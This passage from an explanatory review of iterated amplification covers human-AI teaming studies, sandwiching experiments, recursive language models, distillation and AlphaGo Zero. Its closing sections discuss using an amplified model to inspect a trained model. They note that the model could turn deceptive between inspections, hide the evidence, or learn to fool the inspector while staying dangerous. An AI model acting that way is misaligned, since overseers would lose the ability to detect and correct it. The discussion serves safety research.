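Most of these systems were not language models, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

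Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% cannot show whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Comparing the pair with whichever partner scored higher alone also sets the standard slightly too high, because some partners score higher by luck.

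These averages are a reason to doubt that a person and a model will do better together by default, but they say less about a well-designed Amp(M). In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as H does, but on most of the decision tasks the AI had already produced a complete answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed an average gain, but the estimate was far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results, relative to the stronger partner alone, than those that did not. This is encouraging for a method built on splitting questions, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

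### Sandwiching

A test of Amp(M) needs questions that H cannot answer alone but whose answers somebody knows. One way to get them is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a subject in which M is more able than non-experts but less able than experts. The non-experts answer questions with M's help and without contacting the experts, and researchers use the experts' answers only to mark theirs. The non-experts stand in for people in a future where nobody can check M's work directly.

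The first results were promising. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that this was partly because people cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain could come from a much simpler strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting what the model says. This is close to the exception in the no-free-lunch theorem, where one partner takes over only when completely certain.

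The strategy works, but its benefit shrinks as models improve. Suppose H knows 40% of the answers for certain, and M is equally accurate on the questions H knows and on the rest. If M is right 65% of the time, the strategy gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65, or 79%, a gain of 14 points. If M is right 95% of the time, it gives 97%, a gain of 2 points. If M correctly answers every question H knows, there is no gain. H also never has to find a mistake in M's reasoning, which is the skill H would need to oversee a stronger model.

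### A person free to question the model

To make this strategy less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that non-experts were unlikely to know the answers to, on four subjects: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people first answered four two-option questions alone. They could then question an OpenAI model from 2023 as much as they liked, restart the conversation at any time, and change their answers. The instructions included the cross-examination techniques that had seemed useful in 2022. This setup is very nearly Amp(M), since H decided what to ask the model and which final answer to give, and each restart gave H a fresh copy.

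People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model. The model alone, answering with a single letter and no reasoning, was right 75% of the time, because the researchers had selected the questions so that it would be right on exactly three of the four each person answered. Amp(M) therefore beat H but lost to M, even though M alone used far less computation.

The 192 people gave 768 answers. The model was wrong in 192 of those cases, and people answered 72 of them correctly. But their overall score implies that they also got roughly 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

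In 20 of the 72 corrections, the person only had to ask the question, and the model gave the right answer after giving the wrong one in the earlier test. In 40, the person drew out a contradiction, combined information from several replies, or both. Advocates of amplification hope H will do this, but it happened on only about a fifth of the questions where it was needed.

People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose on average by a factor of about four and a half when it was right, and more than doubled when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues connect the rise for wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is correct. People had been told in the instructions that the model was right most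 of the time, so they had good reason to trust it at first.

The researchers tried to reduce the bias by showing half the people the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. These people were better at spotting the model's wrong answers. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but this is still below 75%, and the planned tests showed no clear overall benefit. In a second study, people researched a model's long answers online. They became more confident in the answers whether or not the answers were correct, so giving H a search engine does not necessarily remove the bias.

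### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Another approach is to have H decide only the questions on which M is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025, later revised). The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate. Careful human raters had already provided reference verdicts.

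The AI fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and gave a verdict, repeating the whole process 50 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence by the share of attempts that agreed with it. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people, who could search the web but had no AI help, averaged 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several people scored 80.6%.

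The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest got about 30 more sentences right, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points to 89.3%.

This is a better test than most because the AI's score already came from a vote over as many as 50 attempts. More attempts of the same kind would probably not have produced the gain, so the people must have contributed something the samples lacked. However, the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the true gain may be a little smaller, although a range of other cut-offs also gave higher scores than the AI's.

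### What kind of help people should see

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work and measured their accuracy separately on sentences the AI had judged correctly and incorrectly. They call it over-reliance when help makes people less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. The table compares each kind of help with no help on the same 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
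|---|---|---|
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | better | no clear change |
| Verdict only | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

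Seeing the quotations, reasoning and verdict together influenced people most, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they accepted its mistakes often enough to cancel the benefit. People who saw only search results and quotations improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% without help. This was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, from about 69% to 73% for individuals.

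This suggests that H should ask copies for quotations and facts before asking for their conclusions. H may then benefit less from M's reasoning, but keeps a more independent view of the evidence.

In a follow-up, the majority verdict of people who saw this evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using these verdicts raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The evidence probably doesn't explain all of this gain, because the follow-up was open to people who had already practised in earlier rounds.

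Practice looks even more important in a later round, where individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Sending the doubtful sentences to these people, still unaided, gave 90.3%. Seeing the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and people who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than people without help. Help that works for a beginner may harm an experienced H, and one test isn't enough to determine which kind is best.

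The study shows that people can add accuracy to a stronger AI, but not that a person can direct copies of a model. A fixed rule decided who judged each sentence, the AI did all the splitting into claims, and people had no influence on the 85% of sentences on which the AI was more confident. In Amp(M), by contrast, H makes every final decision. People who judged all the sentences with AI help beat people without help but did not beat the AI.

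### Tests in 2026

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this gain on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The majority answer from 20 attempts by GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer from several people. Sending some questions to people, based on how confident the people and the model were, gave 69.3% accuracy. That is about four more correct answers out of 952, and Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small.

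The gain could have been larger, since people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but those questions were hard to identify. In the DeepMind study, low confidence was a good sign that the AI might be wrong, but on the deception tasks used by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues found the same problem using more questions and stronger models. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points lower than the better partner's alone.

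Shi and colleagues' data also provide the best current reason to keep a person in the system. People's mistakes were less correlated with a model's mistakes (0.41) than the Sonnet and Gemini models' mistakes were with each other (0.60). Picking the correct answer whenever either a person or one of the models had it would have given 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% when picking between the two models. H could therefore catch some errors that another model would share. But Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which models did badly, so the possible gain from adding a person is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

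Help from the models reduced this advantage. In one condition, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each and no sign of which one Sonnet preferred. People's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Sonnet had got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on questions it had got right. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal that they had become much less useful as a check on the model. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans for robots also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%.

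The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. The models that gave help had no web search, while the models they were compared with had it on two of the eight tasks. Even so, the pattern resembles the earlier results. Xu and colleagues showed people two likely answers on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. People improved by 17.4 points when the model was right, but when it was wrong, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

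Both groups also tested a method that splits questions but gives the person a different job from H's. The model chooses the sub-questions, answers those it is confident about, and leaves the rest to the person. It then combines the answers. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the method raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents and 10 points on factual questions, but lowered it by about 42 points on a set of hard science questions. These figures are very rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight sets.

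The method did not improve deception detection because the model's sub-questions did not address the original question. Given a conversation in which an AI assistant discussed gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A person could therefore answer every sub-question correctly without considering the original one. One advantage of having H choose the sub-questions in Amp(M) is that a person can keep the original purpose in mind, but these experiments did not measure this advantage.

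Shi and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having the model explain how each sub-question related to the overall goal. But on a set of questions about world cultures, the model had already answered 96% of the sub-questions, and in most sessions it left none blank. People spent their time reviewing these answers, whereas H's main task in Amp(M) is to decide what to ask.

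## Putting a model in the human's place

People can direct a model through a few questions each, as they did in the sandwiching experiments. Training takes far more of H's time, because the amplification operator has to run thousands or millions of times and H makes several decisions in each run. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues' training runs used from 6,000 calls to H, for the puzzle about variables defined in terms of earlier ones, to 24,000, for shortest paths. A program played H, but a person who took a minute per call would have needed 100 hours for the first task and 400 for the second. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more calls.

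### A model trained to imitate H

Even these totals are low, because a second model made many of H's decisions. Christiano and colleagues call it H′, the human predictor. Four processes run side by side during training:

1. H answers some questions with help from M, and the system saves a record of each session.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict each sub-question that H asked and each final answer that H gave.
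3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from M.
4. M learns to give the answers from step 3 in a single query.

H′ has an easier task than M because it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines replies. In the permutation puzzle, for example, it has to learn to halve the exponent but not to compute the powers. Training a model directly on correct answers to the puzzles took tens of millions of examples, while H′ needed at most tens of thousands of H's decisions. One person working full-time and spending a minute on each example would need more than eighty years to produce ten million.

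H has to keep taking part as M improves, and H′ has to keep learning from the new sessions. M answers at random at first, so H's early decisions are mostly responses to nonsense, and an H′ trained only on those would have little practice with sensible replies. H′ also has to be very accurate. If it matches H on 99% of decisions and a session takes six decisions, it matches H throughout a session only about 94% of the time.

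The 2018 experiments show that this arrangement works when H follows a fixed rule. Because H′ was imitating a program, they don't show that a model can imitate a person's judgement. The researchers thought that H′ might have to be a high-quality language model for realistic tasks. Such models now exist, but H′ would still have to learn how H handles rare problems from the few sessions in which they come up.

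### Sharing the role between H and M

Hubinger's alternative needs no separate predictor, because M itself takes H's place a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when M is confident. He considers the resulting procedure "effectively the same", and a short calculation shows why, at least when the fraction is fixed.

Suppose that H answers a share p of the questions with access to M, and that M answers the rest directly. As before, H(q, M) is H's answer to question q, and M(q) is M's own. If both are probabilities over possible answers, M is learning to match

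p · H(q, M) + (1 − p) · M(q).

When M matches this mixture exactly, M(q) = p · H(q, M) + (1 − p) · M(q). Subtracting (1 − p) · M(q) from both sides leaves p · M(q) = p · H(q, M). If p is above zero, dividing by p gives M(q) = H(q, M), the same fixed-point equation as when H answers everything. So in principle H can set the standard while answering only one question in a hundred, though training would be slow because the other ninety-nine answers only repeat what M already does. If p is zero, the first equation is true of every model, so H has no influence.

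Sharing out the questions by M's confidence is riskier because p then differs from question to question. If M always keeps the questions it is confident about, p is zero for them and H never corrects a confident mistake. Suppose M keeps the 95% of 10,000 questions on which it is most confident, and is wrong on 2% of those. H never sees the 190 wrong answers. Giving H a random 100 of the 9,500 questions would reveal about two of the mistakes, enough to show that the problem exists but not to fix it.

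*A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, the post that Hubinger cites for this idea, adds an adversary, as in debate, to improve the amplification step. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for iterated amplification.) In one variant, the adversary scores M's answer to each sub-question, and the score sets the probability that the sub-question goes through the whole process again instead of receiving M's direct answer. If that probability never falls to zero, the process sometimes rechecks even confident answers. But an adversary built from the same model might miss the same mistakes.

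### Recursive Language Models

Other recent systems remove H completely. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system, called an RLM, for answering questions about texts too long for a model to read at once. A model called the root does H's job by deciding how to divide the text, what to ask about each piece and how to combine the replies.

The system stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session, a programming environment that runs code piece by piece and remembers the results. The root starts with only basic information about the prompt, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to search the prompt, print parts of it or cut it up. The system runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output. The root keeps writing code in response until it sets a variable that holds the final answer.

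The code can also call a language model. To find every complaint in 5,000 customer messages, the root could write a short loop that sends each message to a fresh copy with the question "Is this a complaint?" and stores the replies in a list. This would save the root from writing 5,000 sub-questions and reading 5,000 replies. The root could also return a list longer than it could write in one go, because the code assembles the answer. This is close to Christiano's universal scheme, in which agents run programs over a large external memory.

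The experiments with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, used the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls to save money. The model in H's role was therefore stronger than the model it consulted, which is the reverse of what people usually hope for with amplification.

Zhang and colleagues used four main tests. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers require combining facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires computing totals that depend on classifying nearly every line of a text by its meaning. OOLONG-Pairs requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the text's length.

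| Score with GPT-5 (%) | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
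| RLM, two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scores zero alone because it can read only 272,000 tokens at a time, and the BrowseComp-Plus prompts have 6 to 11 million. CodeAct is an agent that writes and runs code, but it keeps the whole prompt in its context, so it fails for the same reason. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent, which the researchers also tested with the prompt saved as a file. The summarising method was at a disadvantage because the researchers used the much weaker GPT-5-nano for its summaries to save money.

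The RLM with one level of sub-calls beats GPT-5 alone by a wide margin on every test. The paper also reports a median gain of 13% over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Claude Code ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.1. OpenCode is a better comparison because it also ran on GPT-5. When given the prompt in a file, OpenCode slightly outscored the one-level RLM on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, but scored slightly lower on OOLONG and far lower on OOLONG-Pairs. The RLM's median gain over it across the four tests therefore works out to only about 2%.

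With one level of sub-calls, the average cost per question ranged from $0.11 to $0.99. The highest average was on BrowseComp-Plus, where reading the full prompt with GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. On OOLONG the average was $0.43, about three times the cost of GPT-5 alone, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Most runs were cheap, but a few in which the root did not readily find an answer were expensive. Runs were slow because the system made its sub-calls one at a time.

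### When more copies help

An RLM without sub-calls is a single agent that can read and search the prompt through code. Comparing it with an RLM that has sub-calls shows what the copies add. With GPT-5, one level of sub-calls raised the score by 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs, but by only 3 or 4 on the other two tests.

OOLONG requires thousands of small judgements that ordinary code cannot make. With sub-calls, the root can have a model classify each line and then count the labels with a program. Zhang and colleagues saw the root resort to keyword searches when it had no sub-calls, which works badly when the same meaning can be worded in many ways. On BrowseComp-Plus, a good search often finds the few documents that matter, and a single agent can then read them.

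The comparison did not hold computation equal, but higher spending does not seem to explain the gains. On OOLONG-Pairs, the version with sub-calls scored higher and cost less than half as much, $0.33 against $0.69. On OOLONG, it cost more, $0.43 against $0.37. The version with sub-calls may still have done more computation, because GPT-5-mini is cheaper per token. The tests are also small, with 50 questions in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs, so the 14-point gain on OOLONG-Pairs is uncertain.

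The results for Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, are much less favourable.

| Score with Qwen3-Coder (%) | No sub-calls | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

On CodeQA, the single agent did best and cost a fifth as much as the version with one level of sub-calls. On OOLONG, adding a second level lowered the score by 22 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses at greater depth to coding errors. Qwen3-Coder made many more of these than GPT-5, and with two or more levels, each sub-called model can also write faulty code. Qwen3-Coder also tended to delegate everything, launching thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until the researchers instructed it not to.

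In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the study with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The two tests were OOLONG and finding a single phrase hidden in a long text.

| Score (%) | DeepSeek, hidden phrase | Kimi, hidden phrase | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, one level | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
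| RLM, two levels | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

The method improved only one of the four results, and that improvement is misleading. DeepSeek had found the answers when working alone, but the automatic marking scored them zero because it explained them at length instead of using the required format. Kimi, which already did well on OOLONG, lost about 27 points when it had to use code.

With two levels, some sub-calls were redundant and some output was unusable. In one run, DeepSeek spent over twelve minutes listing and rechecking labels and never gave its answer in the requested form. Kimi sometimes returned the line of code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. When a question asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. DeepSeek's average time on the hidden-phrase test rose from 3.6 seconds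 alone to 89 seconds with one level and 345 seconds with two.

Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so each question counts for five percentage points. DeepSeek's drop from 100% to 70% on the hidden phrase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between one and two levels on OOLONG could easily be. The texts were at most 65,536 tokens long, half the length in the original OOLONG test, so the models needed less help.

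In theory, deeper trees of calls can solve more problems, but these results suggest that the benefit depends on how well the model in H's role manages a session. GPT-5 gained from extra levels on OOLONG-Pairs, while weaker models passed their mistakes down the tree. The system would also have to recognise when a question needs no copies, which the open models did poorly.

### Whether learned splitting carries over

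Developers can train a model to make recursive calls instead of relying on a prompt. They then need to know whether it will still work on questions unlike those in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with a kind of recursive model that three of them had introduced earlier. This kind of model calls itself directly, without writing code.

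They trained small six-layer models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The recursive model works out each part in a separate context. It doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7. A chain-of-thought model learned from the same solutions, but with all the working visible in one long text.

With enough examples, both models were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. On longer expressions, where the working was 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum length in training, the recursive model was right 99.3% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 24.5%. When the working was more than five times the maximum, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%. Guessing a digit would be right about 10% of the time.

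The chain-of-thought model failed because it could get the answers from patterns in the surrounding text instead of doing the calculation. To test this, the researchers built a training set in which a value from deep in the working always equalled the final answer, then used test questions in which it no longer always did. The chain-of-thought model copied the value on 92.7% of the test questions and got 7.0% right. The recursive model got 87.3% right because the value was outside its context, so it had no access to it.

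Yang and colleagues also prove a general result, assuming that training finds the shortest rule that fits its examples. Suppose the rule that uses all the text is shorter than any rule that fits using only the current context. Then the shorter rule's answer to some sub-question must change when the surrounding text changes. Otherwise, one could apply it to the current context alone and get the same answers, which contradicts the assumption that any rule using only the current context is longer.

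This is a good reason to show each copy only its own sub-question, whether a person or a model plays H. But the proof covers only sub-questions that appeared in training, and the experiments tested longer expressions, deeper calls and broken patterns, not new subjects. The function definitions also determined how to split each question into sub-questions, so the recursive model never had to work that out.

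Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about new subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 1,000 sessions in which Qwen3-Coder had played H and Qwen3-8B had answered the sub-questions. The sessions came from a separate set of tasks, yet the trained model's scores on the four main tests rose by a median of 28%. The trained model is a modern counterpart of H′, since it learned mainly how to run a session. But it learned from the decisions and mistakes of a larger model instead of a person. Qwen3-Coder had misused the format for a final answer in 16% of its turns, and a program had to correct those turns before training.

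### Where the standard comes from

H′ approximately preserves the standard that H sets when combining the replies, and sharing the role preserves that standard on every question that H sometimes answers. An RLM has no such link to a person's judgement during the session. Zhang and colleagues did not need one because every test had an answer key. They also used a key to choose the training sessions for Qwen3-8B, discarding any that scored zero.

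The choice between two transit designs has no answer key, and it can depend on how heavily to discount future costs. A model in H's role has to pick a discount rate. Copies of it would probably pick similar rates, so their reports would agree even if the city's residents would reject that trade-off.

People can still put some of their judgement into the instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt improved the root's first attempt at splitting a question, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. On long problems made of connected parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The RLM split some problems so badly that it would have done better to leave them whole. Adding hints about how to split the problems raised its score to 65.6% overall and 32.0% in mathematics.

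A city could write its discount rate into the instructions in the same way. This works only for judgements that somebody anticipated, whereas H can notice during the session that an unexpected one is needed. Some advocates of amplification nevertheless expect AI systems to run the whole process eventually, because developers who wait for a person would fall behind. A critic objects that one AI system would then oversee another, which makes it unclear how people could still correct the result.

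As a compromise, H can make only the final decision and leave the rest to a model. If each question splits into five and there are three levels, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 questions, and H answers one of them. This keeps H's workload manageable, but the model then makes any value judgement that comes up lower in the tree, such as the choice of discount rate.

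## Training a model on its amplified version

Amp(M) needs many queries to answer one question, whether a person or a model plays H. Developers can avoid most of these queries by training M on Amp(M)'s answers until M gives them in a single query. Researchers call this step distillation. H can then consult copies of the improved M, which makes Amp(M) stronger too. The developers can then train M again on Amp(M)'s new answers.

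Suppose H needs to ask five sub-questions in every session. A tree of people five levels deep would need 5^5, or 3,125, queries at its lowest level alone. If M learns the answers at each level before H moves up to the next, H needs only five queries, because M can answer each one without repeating the work below it.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can say whether one line of a log file looks suspicious, so M learns to do that first. The person can also split the defence of the whole network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. M learns larger and larger parts of the job from answers the person put together from smaller answers, and eventually handles the whole job without help.

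### Imitation, approval and reward

Hubinger compares several ways for M to learn from Amp(M). In imitation, Amp(M) answers a question and training makes M more likely to give the same answer. In approval-based training, M answers first, H judges the answer with help from copies of M, and M learns to give answers that H judges more favourably. In reward modelling, a separate model learns to predict H's judgements, and M learns to give answers that this model scores highly.

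If the question is which of two transit designs is better, imitation requires H to write a good comparison, while the other methods only require H to recognise one. Judging is usually easier than writing, so M might learn to make points that H would not have thought of. But M might also learn to write convincing but wrong comparisons. With a reward model, H can judge a sample of comparisons while M trains on many more. Hubinger adds that reward modelling could teach M long-term strategies, which approval of single answers would not reward.

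Perfect imitation leads to HCH, in which people make every decision. Repeated approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models that try to please them, and Hubinger finds it much harder to predict what this tree would do. He notes that approval can also lead to HCH if H scores each answer by how close it is to what H would have said before seeing it. But H then gives M no credit for a better idea.

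### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained M by imitation. A program played H, and the predictor H′ handled most of the questions. H′ and M learned at the same time, so the answers M was learning kept changing as M improved.

| Task | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of a permutation | Where does an item end up after up to 63 steps? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a list of definitions? | 6,000 |
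| Union find | What label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many edges lead from one point to another? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all matching strings? | 10,000 |

In the union-find task, 64 points form eight separate trees, and one point in each tree has a label. H asks a copy for a point on the way to the labelled one, then asks for the label of that point's tree.

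At first H can solve only the questions that need nothing but look-ups, and M learns to copy those answers. M can then help H solve slightly harder questions, M learns those answers too, and the process continues.

The researchers made this easier by starting with puzzles of size 8 and working up to size 64. They increased the size whenever M could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data, not counting cases where H had answered "?". They compared M's answers with Amp(M)'s, so this rule would also work where nobody knows the correct answers. To keep training stable, they had H′ consult a copy of M that used a running average of its recent weights instead of the latest ones.

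M learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on tens of millions of correct answers, although an outside expert would have had to supply only the decisions counted in the table. The researchers consider this a success because the method is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the correct answers.

Amplification only roughly doubled the total computation per question. Producing an amplified answer took several calls, but M trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answer took about as much computation as learning from it. The researchers also made training about ten times faster by having M process each graph or list once and then answer many questions about it.

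### Why M trails Amp(M)

M was always less accurate than Amp(M) on questions of the same depth because it imitated Amp(M) imperfectly. Amp(M) was slightly less accurate at each depth than M was at the depth below, because H needs several correct replies from the lower depth to answer one question at the higher depth.

The permutation puzzle shows how these small losses can build up. H can find σ² and σ³ by look-up alone, so Amp(M) soon gets them all right. Suppose M then learns 99.9% of the correct answers at each depth. For exponents from 4 to 7, H needs two correct replies from M, so Amp(M) is right about 99.8% of the time. M loses another 0.1% when it learns from those answers, so it is right about 99.7% of the time. If mistakes are independent and never cancel out, M's accuracy on exponents from 32 to 63 is 0.999^31, or about 97%. If M learns only 99% of the correct answers at each depth,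 that accuracy falls to 0.99^31, or about 73%. M therefore has to learn the easy questions almost perfectly before it can do well on the hard ones.

The training questions also have to include the sub-questions that H will ask. If M were trained only on exponents above 50, it would never learn σ^31, and H would get poor replies when splitting σ^63. Christiano and colleagues chose exponents across the whole range to prevent this. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to predict which sub-questions H might ask about, say, a transit system, and include them in training.

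The researchers list this as one of four simplifications in their experiments. A program also split the questions, and correct answers were available for every puzzle, which made M's progress easy to measure. Finally, M learned by imitation, although the researchers expected many important applications to need a learned reward.

### AlphaGo Zero

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as very similar to expert iteration, in which a search procedure improves on a network's choices and the network learns from the improved choices. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind (2017) built without records of human games, uses expert iteration, and its results measure how much an amplifier can add.

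As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, the network looks at a position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search then explores possible continuations, using p and v as a guide, with 1,600 simulations per move during training. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves. Training adjusts the network to reduce

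(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all moves, z is 1 if the player goes on to win and −1 otherwise, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term does the job of distillation, since it makes the network's probabilities match those of the search.

The first term has no counterpart in amplification. The rules of Go determine z, so if the search misjudges a position, training on lost games will eventually correct the network's estimate. M is trained only on Amp(M)'s answers, so if H consistently makes the same mistake when combining replies, M learns the mistake and nothing in the training corrects it.

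After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 playing alone and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. By the Elo formula, this gap of 2,130 points gives the network alone less than one chance in 100,000 of beating the network with search. The gap is also evidence of how much distillation can leave out, because the network had spent those 40 days learning to match the search.

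The network had still learned a great deal. Its rating without search was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. The program became stronger by imitating an amplified version of itself than it would have by imitating people, and advocates of amplification hope for the same result in other fields. But search is a fixed procedure that reliably finds better moves in Go, and there is much less evidence that H reliably finds better answers.

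### Using Amp(M) to inspect M

Amp(M) can also check M for dangerous behaviour during training. In one of Hubinger's proposals, H inspects each new M before it replaces the version that the copies run on. With help from the previous version, H uses transparency tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a network, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. If H finds a serious problem, the developers can correct it or try a different approach.

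The inspector is always at least as capable as the system that M was learning to imitate, since both are Amp(M). But M could become more capable than its inspector if it found a more efficient way of doing the same work. M could also become deceptive between two inspections and hide the evidence before H looked for it, and hiding it may be easier than finding it.

Hubinger's alternative is to make the inspection part of the training. In its simplest form, M would learn to reduce

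imitation loss + λ × P,

where P is Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability that M will do something catastrophic and λ sets how much this counts. Training would then push M away from deception from the start, when it should be easier to prevent. The danger is that M might learn to get a low P while remaining dangerous, because training rewards whatever satisfies the inspector. This method could also require much more of H's time, since H has to keep producing estimates instead of inspecting M occasionally.

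H might find it easier to check for a property that rules out deception than to look for deception itself. Hubinger suggests myopia, meaning that M chooses each answer by some fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the answer's effects.

The training method affects how well these inspections work. If M learns from approval, it has an incentive to fool H, who relies on copies of M to do the inspecting. Hubinger thinks approval might also help the inspections, because it could teach M to give H more useful information. He reports no experiments that would settle which effect is larger.

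### Language models that learn from their own longer work

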